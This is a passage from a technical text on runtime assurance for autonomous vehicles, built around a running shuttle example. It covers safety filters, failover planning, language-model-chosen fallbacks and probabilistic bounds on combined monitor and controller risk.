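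With shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then reached the goal. The primary function was in control for 87.5% of the steps with gatekeeper and 55.3% with shielding. The longer search raised the average computing time from 1.3 to 10.9 milliseconds, but running the alternatives in parallel brought it back to 1.3. These figures are averages over only five trials. Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on predicting both the obstacle and the primary function, here for up to ten seconds. That would be difficult for the shuttle's learned controller, because the monitor would have to predict the camera images the controller will respond to.

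### Altering a command instead of replacing it

Instead of replacing the primary function's command, a safety filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe, often with the help of a barrier function, h, which is zero or positive for recoverable states and negative outside the set. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets h decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In the ideal mathematical model, h then never becomes negative. Among the allowed commands, the filter chooses the one closest to the primary function's proposal.

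Hobbs and colleagues derive such a filter for a simple vehicle approaching a wall. The same steps work for the shuttle, with h = 2ad − v². The distance d shrinks at the rate v, and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration u, so dh/dt = −2v(a + u). The condition becomes

u ≤ αh/(2v) − a.

With a = 6 m/s², α = 1 per second and a speed of 13.9 m/s, the filter would forbid acceleration at 30 metres from the obstacle. If the shuttle were still travelling at that speed closer in, it would have to brake at no less than 2.2 m/s² at 25 metres, 4.3 m/s² at 20 metres and the full 6 m/s² at 16.1 metres. Passengers would feel a gradual intervention instead of a sudden emergency stop, and the filter would not change the commands of a controller that already brakes hard enough.

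The calculation ignores delay. With the shuttle's half-second delay, a command calculated at 25 metres takes effect at about 18 metres. The filter would have commanded 2.2 m/s² when the shuttle needed 5.2. *Delay-Certified Readiness Barriers for Overactuated Multirotor Allocation Without Lipschitz Constants* (2026) gives an extreme example from a six-rotor drone. An earlier method allowed for delay by adding a margin to the barrier, but it could guarantee safety only for delays of up to 0.63 milliseconds. The paper instead aims to check each command against every permitted timing of the motors' response.

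Barrier functions are also hard to find for complex vehicles with limited brakes and steering. The filter must solve an optimisation problem in every control cycle, which is quick for some vehicle models, but Jäger and colleagues warn that for others engineers may be unable to guarantee a solution in time. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases in which the filter finds no solution, so a system with a filter still needs a failover plan.

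Another way to avoid an abrupt change is to blend the two commands, gradually giving the backup more weight. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes this approach. But a mixture of two safe commands may be unsafe. If the primary function steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the average of the two commands leads straight into it. Engineers therefore have to prove that the mixture is safe, which is generally harder than proving it for the backup alone.

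### Returning control to the primary function

If the monitor returned control as soon as its switching condition cleared, the system could alternate rapidly between the two functions. This chatter wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Desai and colleagues prevent an immediate return to the backup by letting the primary function regain control only inside a smaller, safer set, where no command could take the system out of the safe set within 2Δ. They also require that the backup can always reach this smaller set, so that the primary function eventually regains control. The programmer has to choose the interval and the size of the return set. A long interval keeps the backup in control for longer, while a short interval and a large return set increase the risk of repeated switching.

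Jäger and colleagues likewise return control only when the robot is well inside a stable region. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps the backup in control for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle. Filters may chatter too. Hobbs and colleagues say barrier functions eliminate the problem because the command changes smoothly with the state, but Jäger and colleagues say small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. The smoothness result holds for an ideal model, so developers should test a filter with realistic sensor noise.

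None of these return conditions shows that the primary function has recovered. If the shuttle's controller fails to detect a parked car, the monitor will stop the shuttle, which is safe while stationary. If the controller then regains control, it will drive forward again, and the monitor will brake again. Hobbs and colleagues call a design "latched" if the backup keeps control until a separate release condition holds. For the shuttle, the developers might require a clear path for five seconds after the first stop and a human decision after the second.

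### Commands that close off later options

A rule that always requires an immediate return to the backup can forbid useful behaviour. Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, show this with a one-tenth-scale car that must not pass a clock tower, 2.54 metres from the start, unless it is travelling faster than 2 m/s. The backup can meet this requirement by stopping before the tower, but only if the car is slow enough. To pass the tower at the required speed, the car has to leave the region from which the backup can stop it in time.

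Their design lets the car leave that region if the primary function first proposes a complete, safe way to finish the manoeuvre:

1. At each step, the mechanism requests a sequence of future commands.
2. It calculates all the states that the sequence could lead to, given bounded disturbances such as drag. A monitor generated from the temporal-logic rule tracks whether the car has broken the rule or satisfied it for good.
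3. If every outcome ends in a state that the backup can handle, or in which the car has already satisfied the rule, the mechanism applies the first command and stores the rest.
4. If the next proposal fails this check, the mechanism carries out the stored sequence and then hands over to the backup.

Abate and colleagues prove that the system never breaks the rule if it starts in the backup's region and the disturbances stay within their limits. In the test, the team delayed a human driver's commands by 250 milliseconds to obtain a sequence from them. The driver first proposed safe commands and then unsafe ones. The mechanism used the stored sequence, and the car passed the tower fast enough. The published demonstration is a single scenario on a straight track, so it is mainly useful for showing how the design works.

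The opposite problem arises when a command is safe for the moment but makes it impossible to complete the journey. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied this in a highway simulator. They gave a car required checkpoints, restricted zones and a limited fuel budget, then introduced faults into its high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would make driving unsafe or the mission impossible. The car then follows its lane and slows down. They ran each method 108 times:

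| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Average number of interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Mission check of the current state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction of driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Collision-avoidance software (ORCA) | 40% | 0% | 41% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
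| Prediction of driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The three methods that considered only driving safety could not detect mission faults, because they had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel. The current-state check detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more missions with it than with no protection, because the check often intervened too late. Predicting further ahead raised the success rate from 52% at one step to 72% at four, with almost no further gain at eight.

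Predicting further ahead can also make the monitor reject feasible commands. In runs without faults, it rejected 1% of feasible commands when it predicted one step ahead, 8% at four steps and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The irregular pattern suggests that there were too few of these runs to establish a trend. In a smaller test, with 36 runs per method, a neural network generated the commands, and the full monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

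Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 unsuccessful runs that used their monitor. The fallback activated in all of them but was not sufficient, and 24 involved a driving safety failure. In nine, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. The design checks whether the primary function's command leads to acceptable states, but not whether the fallback can recover from those states, so it lacks the kind of guarantee that Desai and colleagues prove. Mission success is also not the same as safety, so for a safety case the fall in restricted-zone violations from 31% to 15% matters more than the number of completed journeys.

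The shuttle could face a similar problem at a railway crossing with a queue of cars beyond it. If it drove onto the tracks, it could still brake without an immediate collision, but it would stop on the tracks. The developers therefore have to exclude such places from the acceptable end states when they calculate the recoverable set.

### Evidence for the timing claims

The shuttle's timing argument combines several kinds of evidence, because a proof of the switching rule takes the delays and braking performance as given.

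| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The backup always takes over in a recoverable state. | Proof, based on stated limits for the interval, delays and possible commands |
| Braking stops the shuttle from every state in the recoverable set. | Proof for the vehicle model, with braking trials on each type of surface to support the model |
| The monitor runs every 0.1 s and finishes each check within 0.1 s. | Worst-case analysis of the program and its scheduling, with measurements on the shuttle's own computer under full load |
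| The signal reaches the brakes within 0.05 s. | Worst-case analysis of the network, and tests of a timeout that starts braking if messages stop |
| Brake pressure builds up within 0.15 s. | Measurements with cold, hot and worn brakes |

*Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) accounts for the time needed to renew a safety guarantee by requiring the old guarantee to last longer than the renewal time plus one sampling interval. But the proof assumes that the system switches to its fallback instantly. A developer who used this result for the shuttle would have to add the time taken by the message and the brakes.

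Timing measurements from one computer do not establish that a system will switch in time on another. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that a controller and safety filter for adaptive cruise control took about 2 milliseconds per step on average, but limits this result to the computer used in the test. Even measurements on the computer that the system will run on can miss the slowest case.

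When detection delay has no firm upper limit, developers can use probabilities instead. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes a model by Kaczmarek that combines a monitor's measured error rates with the distribution of its detection delays to set an upper bound on the probability of failure over a given period. The safety case must then include the remaining probability of a late response in its overall risk estimate.

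*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) shows how to record where the figures in a latency budget come from. For a robot that stops when someone crosses a light barrier, it labels each delay as specified by the manufacturer, configured by the engineers or measured. The light barrier takes 11 milliseconds according to its data sheet, and the safety controller takes 15 to 40 milliseconds in measurements. The budget lists 30 to 39 milliseconds for the wireless link, with an upper limit of 192. If the shuttle used such a link, budgeting for 39 milliseconds instead of 192 would make its calculated stopping distance about two metres too short.

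## Arguing that the failover plan is safe

Switching in time ensures only that the backup starts from a state it can handle. The backup must also be in working order, rely on nothing that has failed, and leave the passengers somewhere safe.

### The parts of the failover claim

The shuttle's developers could claim that whenever the monitor signals, the backup brings the shuttle to an acceptable end state without harming anyone. That requires five things:

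- The backup is available when the monitor signals.
- It works from every state in which the monitor may signal.
- It does not depend on whatever has failed.
- It reaches a suitable end state.
- The shuttle remains safe there until help arrives or it can resume the journey.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of how vehicles can prepare for faults and hazards, put the requirement on the end state mathematically. Let x_k be the vehicle's state k steps after the failover begins, S the set of safe states, and M the set of states that count as a minimal risk condition. For some finite number of steps K, the backup must ensure that

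x_k ∈ S for k = 0, …, K, and x_k ∈ M for all k ≥ K.

As with the recoverable set, the vehicle must stay safe on the way and afterwards. The formula does not specify which states belong in M, and choosing them is often the hardest decision in the plan.

NASA's preliminary recommendations, by Brat and Pai, cover most of the other points. The evidence in the table is invented.

| NASA's recommendation for the backup | Label | Possible evidence for the shuttle |
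|---|---|---|
| Its availability matches the criticality of the runtime assurance. | FO-3 | A brake test before every trip |
| It is correct and safe from any viable state when the monitor detects a violation. | RV-10 | A proof for the vehicle model, and braking trials |
| It covers all foreseeable operating conditions. | FO-1 | Trials on the route's steepest hill, with a full load |
| Conditions that disable the primary function do not disable it. | FO-2 | A separate brake computer and battery |
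| The operating domain assumed in its design matches the real one. | FO-DP1 | A comparison of the trial conditions with route records |
| It does not conflict with the primary function. | FO-4 | A switch that lets only one source command the brakes |

Availability needs particular attention because a fault can stay hidden in a backup that may go unused for months. If a brake actuator fails on average once in 10,000 hours and engineers test it every 1,000 hours, it will be out of order about 5% of the time, since a fault goes undetected for half the test interval on average. Testing every 10 hours reduces this to 0.05%. Duplicate brakes and steering also help, but Zheng and colleagues note that duplicates add cost and weight, and that the logic for switching between them can fail.

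Designers can make the backup independent of a failure by reducing the information it needs. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop" that uses only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors, for a vehicle that has lost power and all external positioning. However, they warn that many such designs assume the vehicle detects a fault at once. When a camera gradually drifts out of calibration, there is no clear moment to switch to the backup.

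### Outside the operating domain

Evidence about foreseeable conditions loses its force when the vehicle leaves its operating domain. Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume the safety guarantees still hold there. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, therefore give this situation its own branch of the safety case. The branch claims that the system remains sufficiently safe outside the domain, and it has three supporting claims:

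- The system recognises when it is leaving the domain.
- It follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe outside.
- It stays safe during every transition across the boundary.

No system can recognise the boundary perfectly. In one of the guidance's examples, a farm robot is allowed to work in rain but not in snow, and cannot detect when sleet has become snow. Developers can allow for this with a margin, for example by setting a limit of 12 km/h for a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h. They can also use an indirect measurement. If a car's automatic wipers switch to their rapid setting before the rain reaches the permitted maximum, that setting can serve as the limit.

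To check the transitions, analysts define four states, according to whether the system is inside or outside the domain and whether it is operating autonomously. They then ask how each change between states could go wrong. An autonomous ship, for example, could keep control when the channel becomes too narrow for it, or hand over control in a wide channel when the crew is not ready. Autonomy should never be switched on outside the domain. With this analysis, the shuttle's developers would find a fault in their release rule, which lets the controller drive on after the path has been clear for five seconds. If the shuttle had stopped because of heavy rain, the rule could let it drive on while the rain was just as heavy.

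The failover strategy has to suit conditions outside the system's operating domain, where the usual backup may be wrong. A drone that normally lands when it has a problem should not do so after a storm has blown it out to sea. Hawkins and colleagues accept that developers can analyse only those outside conditions they can imagine. They also ask developers to document which risks each group accepts, because passengers and other road users bear risks that engineers usually judge for them.

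### Five ways to recover

The available actions differ mainly in how much of the vehicle must still work.

| Action | Suitable when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the course | A command is wrong but the sensors and brakes work. | The correction relies on the same bad data, or on a vehicle model that ignores ice. |
| Continue with reduced capability | The loss is partial, such as a shorter sensor range. | The loss keeps growing, or slow driving is itself dangerous. |
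| Stop | Continuing is more dangerous than standing still. | The vehicle would block a railway or a fast lane, or traffic behind cannot stop. |
| Return to the operating domain | The vehicle can reverse the excursion. | It cannot change the cause, or the way back is more dangerous. |
| Hand control to a person | There is time, and the person is alert and practised. | Seconds matter, or the person lacks information. |

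An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can correct the problem by rising, but a car caught in a storm cannot change the weather. A satellite that loses contact can enter a safe mode, turn its solar panels to the sun and wait for commands. Hawkins and colleagues note that waiting is harder for a road vehicle, which must protect its occupants and everyone around it in the meantime.

Handing control to a person is slow. In experiments cited by the guidance, drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car. At full speed, the shuttle would travel almost 490 metres in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene, lose skills they seldom use, and may override a safe manoeuvre because they misunderstand it. A remote operator has even less information than a driver in the vehicle. The shuttle's developers would do better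 to design it to stop automatically and ask the operator only what to do next.

For road vehicles the minimal risk condition is usually a standstill, but a stationary vehicle can still be a hazard, as robotaxi operators have found. The developers could choose among several places to stop. Braking in the lane takes a little over two seconds and needs only the brakes. Pulling over to the kerb also needs steering and a way to check that the space is free. Driving to the next passenger stop, perhaps 300 metres away, takes almost a minute at 20 km/h and needs nearly everything the shuttle uses in normal operation. The better places to stop therefore require more of the shuttle's equipment to work just after a fault has occurred. A sensible plan ranks the places and has the shuttle use the best one it can reach with the equipment that still works, so the safety case must also cover the logic that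 makes this choice.

Researchers have used formal methods to generate logic that provably selects the right mode, for example after a system loses satellite positioning. Zheng and colleagues caution that such proofs cover a simplified model with a few discrete modes and are still hard to relate to the motion of a real vehicle in a high-speed emergency stop. Methods that verify the stopping path itself often assume that other drivers obey traffic rules, and the manoeuvre may cause a collision if they don't.

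The review divides current planning methods by when they prepare the response. Reactive methods act once the vehicle has identified a problem, and are the most common choice for internal faults such as a broken sensor. Proactive methods plan for several possible futures at once. For example, a car approaching a junction may follow a path that lets it either proceed or stop, and decide once it sees whether the other driver yields. This avoids some unnecessary braking, but the computation grows quickly with the number of futures, and the vehicle is protected only in the futures the plan includes. The two approaches work well together if every planned future ends in a state from which a reactive backup can keep the vehicle safe.

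### A controller that always keeps a fallback

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, apply this idea to the failure of learned perception. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their version accepts an action only if a safe fallback will still exist afterwards:

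1. Engineers identify measurements that remain accurate when perception fails. For a taxiing aircraft, this is its speed.
2. They choose a "recovery set" of end states in which a simple policy can keep the system safe with those measurements alone. An aircraft that has stopped and applies no power stays where it is.
3. They set a limit on the perception errors that the controller must tolerate in normal operation.
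4. At each step, the controller makes two plans. The nominal plan pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only the reliable measurements, and must reach the recovery set safely for every disturbance and perception error within the limits.
5. Both plans must begin with the same action, which the controller carries out before planning again.
6. If the monitor signals, the system follows the rest of the stored fallback plan and then applies the simple policy.

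The shared first action keeps the fallback available. Suppose perception works at one step and fails at the next. The controller made the stored plan while it still had a reliable estimate, and the system has already carried out that plan's first action, so it can continue the plan without the camera. If perception instead still works at the next step, the rest of the old plan remains a safe fallback, and the controller can look for a better one. By induction, a fallback exists at every step, provided that one existed at the start and the monitor catches the first excessive error.

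In simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road on which it must not land, with safe ground on both sides. The controller slowed the drone and kept a landing on the near side available until it found a plan that reached the far side. A comparison controller looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road. The shuttle could do the same as the first controller at a railway crossing, keeping a stop before the tracks available until it has a plan to clear them without its cameras.

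The aircraft test used the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline. The team trained it on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and the controller tolerated errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in distance. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. The team set the monitor's threshold by conformal calibration on 100 runs, taking only the first excessive error from each.

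In 900 further runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the calculated bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the team allowed only 5% misses. With an allowed risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Of the aircraft that stopped, more than 80% would have left it without the intervention, and the rest stopped unnecessarily.

The guarantee for a whole run is

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − D,

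where δ is the chosen risk, m is the number of calibration runs with a perception fault, and D measures how far the faults in service differ from those in calibration, from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.08, 49 faults and no difference, the run is safe with a probability of at least 90%. If D is 0.2, the bound drops to 70%. Developers generally cannot calculate a tight limit on D without further assumptions, so they need evidence that the weather and the controller's behaviour match the calibration runs.

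Even with D at zero, a 90% guarantee is far too weak for a passenger vehicle, although the observed result was much better. The guarantee also assumes that the speed measurement never fails and that disturbances stay within known limits. The safety condition covered only the distance from the centreline, so a stationary aircraft counted as safe even if another was about to land. The design also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. The experiment therefore supports the claims that the fallback stays reachable and needs no camera, but the developers still have to justify the end state.

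### Fallbacks chosen by foundation models

A fixed fallback may be wrong for reasons that speed and distance measurements don't reveal. For example, a flat roof is a good emergency landing site for a drone unless the building is on fire. Some researchers therefore use foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) to interpret the scene and help choose the response.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, which lets a language model choose from a list of fallback options that engineers have prepared. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier, uneventful operation. If it finds nothing similar, the language model decides whether to continue or take one of the options, such as landing in a field. While the model is deciding, the controller follows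 a path from which all the options on offer remain reachable, which usually means slowing down.

The team proved that the vehicle stays within its physical limits and reaches the chosen option within the planning horizon. The proof assumes that at least one option is reachable at the start, that the model responds within a fixed time, and that the vehicle moves exactly as predicted. A drone reached the model's chosen option in all 500 simulated scenarios. It did so in only 23% when the planner did not account for the model's delay, and in 15% when the planner began planning a recovery only after the alarm.

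The 100% figure measures how often the drone reached the place the model chose, not whether the model chose well. In a test with written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones, so it would have continued in about one dangerous scene in nine. The test did not measure whether GPT-4 picked the best fallback, which Sinha and colleagues leave to later work. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would have to test the model actually on board.

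Delay is the other weakness. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer, but in the team's timing tests GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when reasoning step by step. The shuttle would travel about 260 metres in those 19 seconds. The delay in reaching a remote computer also has no firm upper limit, so the plan needs a default for when no answer comes.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning before the alarm and gives the models more freedom. It starts from general descriptions such as "empty flat roofs". During normal flight, one model marks matching places in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds, and another lists possible dangers, such as high temperatures or nearby people. After an alarm, the system checks whether the surroundings resemble any listed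 danger more closely than known safe scenes do. It then plans a path to one of the marked places. Each check takes about 0.01 seconds. Planning the path takes 1.3 seconds on average, in which time the shuttle would travel 18 metres at full speed.

The system classified scenes well but not consistently. Ganai and colleagues tested it with several models that convert text into numbers for comparison. The table shows the average of the share of dangerous scenes and the share of safe scenes that the system identified correctly.

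| Text model | Boat scenes | Road scenes | Scenes from a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage AI | 97% | 89% | 73% |
| Qwen2 | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 81% | 90% | 66% |

The boat and road scenes were synthetic. The best model for the boat was mediocre on the real robot, and a developer has to choose one model before deployment, so the best score in each column is too optimistic. Even Qwen2 missed 18% of the robot's dangerous scenes. The model that marks landing places sometimes chose spots near people or cars. The design also assumes stationary destinations and keeps a fixed distance from hazards, which would not suit a lane with moving traffic.

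The argument for such systems is that no engineer can list every situation outside the operating domain, so a fixed fallback will also sometimes be the wrong one. But the model has to perform best in the scenes for which nobody has test data. Zheng and colleagues call this a "verification gap": engineers can often prove that a vehicle respects physical limits, but they mostly have only test results for its understanding of a scene.

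| Design | What developers can verify beforehand | What depends on a model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fallback | The route to the end state, and the end state itself in stated conditions | Nothing |
| AESOP | Each option on the list, and that the options stay reachable while the model answers | Whether to intervene, and which option to take |
| FORTRESS | That the planned path avoids the areas marked as dangerous | The destinations, the list of dangers and the marked areas |

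AESOP is easier to defend in a safety case because a wrong answer from the model still leads to a place that engineers have examined. But the model improves safety only when one of the options has become dangerous, and in those cases its error rate belongs in the risk calculation. If every option were always acceptable, the model would only add convenience. For the shuttle, a model could reasonably advise the remote operator after a stop, but emergency braking should not wait for its answer.

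### The shuttle's failover plan

Several triggers can occur together, so the plan needs an order of priority. Emergency braking for an object in the path overrides everything else, including the instruction to clear a railway crossing. Otherwise, the shuttle takes the most restrictive response that applies. After any stop, it keeps its brakes and hazard lights on, and the operator sends a crew if it cannot continue. If crews can take up to 30 minutes to arrive, the developers must show that the lights, door controls and cabin ventilation keep working for at least that long without the main battery. This example plan and its evidence are invented.

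| Trigger | Backup | End state | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An object is in the path and the controller is not braking enough. | Emergency braking | Standstill in the lane | Proof of the switching rule; braking trials with a full load | Standing passengers may fall, or a car may hit the shuttle from behind. |
| The LiDAR no longer registers the surveyed lamp posts. | Lower speed, matched to the remaining range | Next passenger stop, or the kerb if the range keeps falling | Trials with dirt and artificial rain | The range may fall faster than the shuttle can slow down. |
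| The estimated grip is too low. | Gentle slowing to 30 km/h | Continued service at low speed, or the next stop | Braking trials on wet and icy surfaces | A short patch of ice may give no warning. |
| The camera network appears unreliable. | Gentle braking, with the LiDAR monitor still active | Kerb, if the LiDAR shows free space; otherwise the lane | Calibration on recorded failures; tests with covered cameras | Snow may affect the cameras and the LiDAR together. |
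| The main computer or its power supply fails. | Braking by a separate computer, using wheel speed only | Standstill in the lane | Tests that cut the power at each point on the route | On a bend, the shuttle may leave its lane before it stops. |
| Any other trigger occurs at the railway crossing. | Braking before the tracks, or driving on at low speed if already on them | Before the tracks, or in the space reserved beyond them | Entry only when the far side is free; tests without cameras | Another car may take the reserved space, or a power failure may leave the shuttle on the tracks. |
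| The remote operator does not answer after a stop. | Brakes stay on; automatic call to the emergency line | The same standstill, until a crew arrives | Tests with the radio link disconnected | Passengers may open the doors and step into traffic. |

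## Combining monitor, autonomy and failover in one risk claim

The last of the shuttle's five claims is that the combined risk is acceptable. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate usually underestimates that risk. For example, if the controller fails dangerously in one encounter in 1,000, and the monitor would miss the failure in one encounter in 1,000, multiplication gives one accident in a million encounters.

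### Why failure probabilities do not multiply

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the components fail independently, and some situations are hard for both. Suppose that 10% of the shuttle's encounters happen in heavy rain, and that each component fails in 1% of the rainy encounters but never in dry ones. Each component then fails in 0.1% of all encounters, as before. Even if rain is the only thing that connects their failures, both fail in 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all encounters, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate that multiplication gives.

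The general formula, which Littlewood and Rushby take from earlier work on duplicated software, is

P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

P_A and P_B are the average failure probabilities of the two components. θ_A and θ_B are their failure probabilities in a particular situation, which measure how difficult that situation is for each. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both. To calculate it, engineers would need to know how difficulty varies across all situations, and they rarely do.

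Common-cause failures link components more directly. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after the same numeric overflow shut down both of its inertial reference units, which ran identical software. The shuttle's controller and monitor run different software, but they share a LiDAR, so a LiDAR fault could affect both.

Some developers accept that the failures may be related but argue that multiplying the two failure probabilities is still safe because they deliberately overstated both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, reject this argument because nobody knows how to show that the overstatement outweighs the dependence between the failures. In the rain example, the developers would have to overstate each figure about threefold, which they could work out only if they already knew the covariance.

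### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around the problem for very simple monitors. Their approach grew out of the assessment of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. Either of two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The primary one had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim the code was faultless, and assessors required the system to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The secondary one was hard-wired and so much simpler that it might have had no design faults.

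A "perfect" monitor never misses a dangerous failure, however long it runs, though it may have harmless flaws. Assessors can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, but they can give a probability that it is not. One way to interpret this probability is as the share of monitors that would contain at least one dangerous fault if many teams built the same monitor with the same methods.

This changes the calculation because a perfect monitor is perfect in every situation, including heavy rain, so the assessors no longer need to know which situations are hard for both components.

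### Deriving the bound

Let f_A be the rate at which the primary function fails dangerously, and p_B1 the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to missed hazards. The argument considers a short interval of time:

1. A missed hazard requires the primary function to fail and the monitor not to detect it. Only an imperfect monitor can do that. The probability of a missed hazard is therefore at most the probability that the primary function fails and the monitor is imperfect.
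2. If f_A and p_B1 are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect gives no information about whether the primary function will fail in this interval. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.
3. Dividing by the length of the interval gives a rate of missed hazards of at most f_A × p_B1.

The bound is cautious, because it gives no credit for the failures that an imperfect monitor would still catch.

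Assessors don't know f_A or p_B1 exactly, so F_A and P_B1 are the average values under their beliefs. Multiplying these averages is correct only if the beliefs about f_A and p_B1 are independent. They may not be. An assessor who sees the controller fail in testing may begin to suspect that the developers misunderstood the safety requirements, and so trust the monitor less too. If the assessor thinks it equally likely that f_A and p_B1 are both 80% below their averages or both 80% above them, the expected product is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

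Littlewood and Rushby argue that independent beliefs are plausible for a monitored system. The primary function is complex and follows detailed operational requirements, while the monitor is a short check of a property from the safety case. They put the remaining connections, such as common sensors, into a separate term, M1. It is the rate of missed hazards caused by mechanisms that the two components share. The final bound, written with plain letters, is

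missed-hazard rate ≤ M1 + FA × PB1,

where FA and PB1 exclude anything already counted in M1.

What goes into M1 matters a great deal. For two protection systems like those at Sizewell, Littlewood and Rushby also allow for shared misunderstandings of the requirements, and suggest a cautious probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand. British nuclear assessors use the same figure as a limit on claims about common causes, however good the evidence. If one system has a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the other has a 10⁻² probability of being imperfect, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from common causes.

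They leave this allowance out for monitored systems because the monitor and the primary function are so different. That may be too generous, because by their own account, the same mistaken idea about how to judge a computer's health affected both the control computers and the warning logic in the Airbus fuel emergency. The shuttle's developers would be wise to include shared misunderstandings in M1.

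The bound also takes the monitored property as given, so imperfect fidelity needs a term of its own.

### The separate bound for false alarms

The primary function cannot raise a false alarm, so its low failure rate does not help here. If the monitor is perfect in this respect, it raises none. If it is imperfect, it raises them at some rate. Littlewood and Rushby therefore obtain

false-alarm rate ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2.

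M2 is the rate of false alarms from shared mechanisms, PB2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and FB2 is its false-alarm rate if it is imperfect. PB1 and PB2 can differ widely, since a monitor that signals constantly misses nothing but raises false alarms.

To combine the two bounds, they multiply each by the cost of its worst consequence:

risk ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + FB2 × PB2).

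The second part of the sum is the risk introduced by adding the monitor. If a false alarm could be catastrophic and there is no evidence about FB2, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that PB2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing that produces no false alarms could support an FB2 of around 10⁻³, and a PB2 of 10⁻³ might then be enough.

These figures do not suit the shuttle's monitor, which sometimes mistakes plastic bags for solid objects. Its PB2 is 1 because it is known to be imperfect, so its developers have to measure how often it raises false alarms and how often the resulting stops hurt someone. One false alarm per 1,000 hours and one injury per 1,000 such stops would give 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour.

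### Adding the backup and working out the total

Littlewood and Rushby's formula covers events only up to the alarm, which a larger system must then respond to. For a vehicle, the calculation needs a further term, not in their paper, for failures of the failover. The monitor detects dangerous failures at a rate of at most FA, so this term is at most FA × q, where q is the probability that the failover fails after such a detection.

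The following invented example treats all accidents as equally serious. The controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, so FA is 10⁻⁴ per hour.

| Cause of the accident | Calculation | Accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| A shared mechanism disables or misleads the monitor | M1 = 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |
| The monitor itself misses the failure | FA × PB1 = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ | 0.1 |
| The failover fails | FA × q = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² | 1.0 |
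| A false alarm causes harm | 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.1 |

The monitor reduces the shuttle's accident rate about 32-fold, from 10⁻⁴ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, rather than the 1,000-fold that a PB1 of 10⁻³ might suggest. A fleet that drives 400,000 hours a year would have slightly more than one accident a year instead of 40.

The monitor's own imperfection contributes least to the total. Making PB1 ten times smaller would reduce the total only from 3.1 to 3.01 accidents per million hours. A tenfold improvement in any one of M1, q or the harmful false alarms would reduce it to 2.2, and a tenfold improvement in all three would reduce it to 0.4. After a certain point, further proofs about the monitor's code therefore reduce the risk much less than a second sensor or better brakes would.

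The example assumes that the monitored property captures every dangerous failure. If it left out 1% of them, the accident rate would rise by one per million hours.

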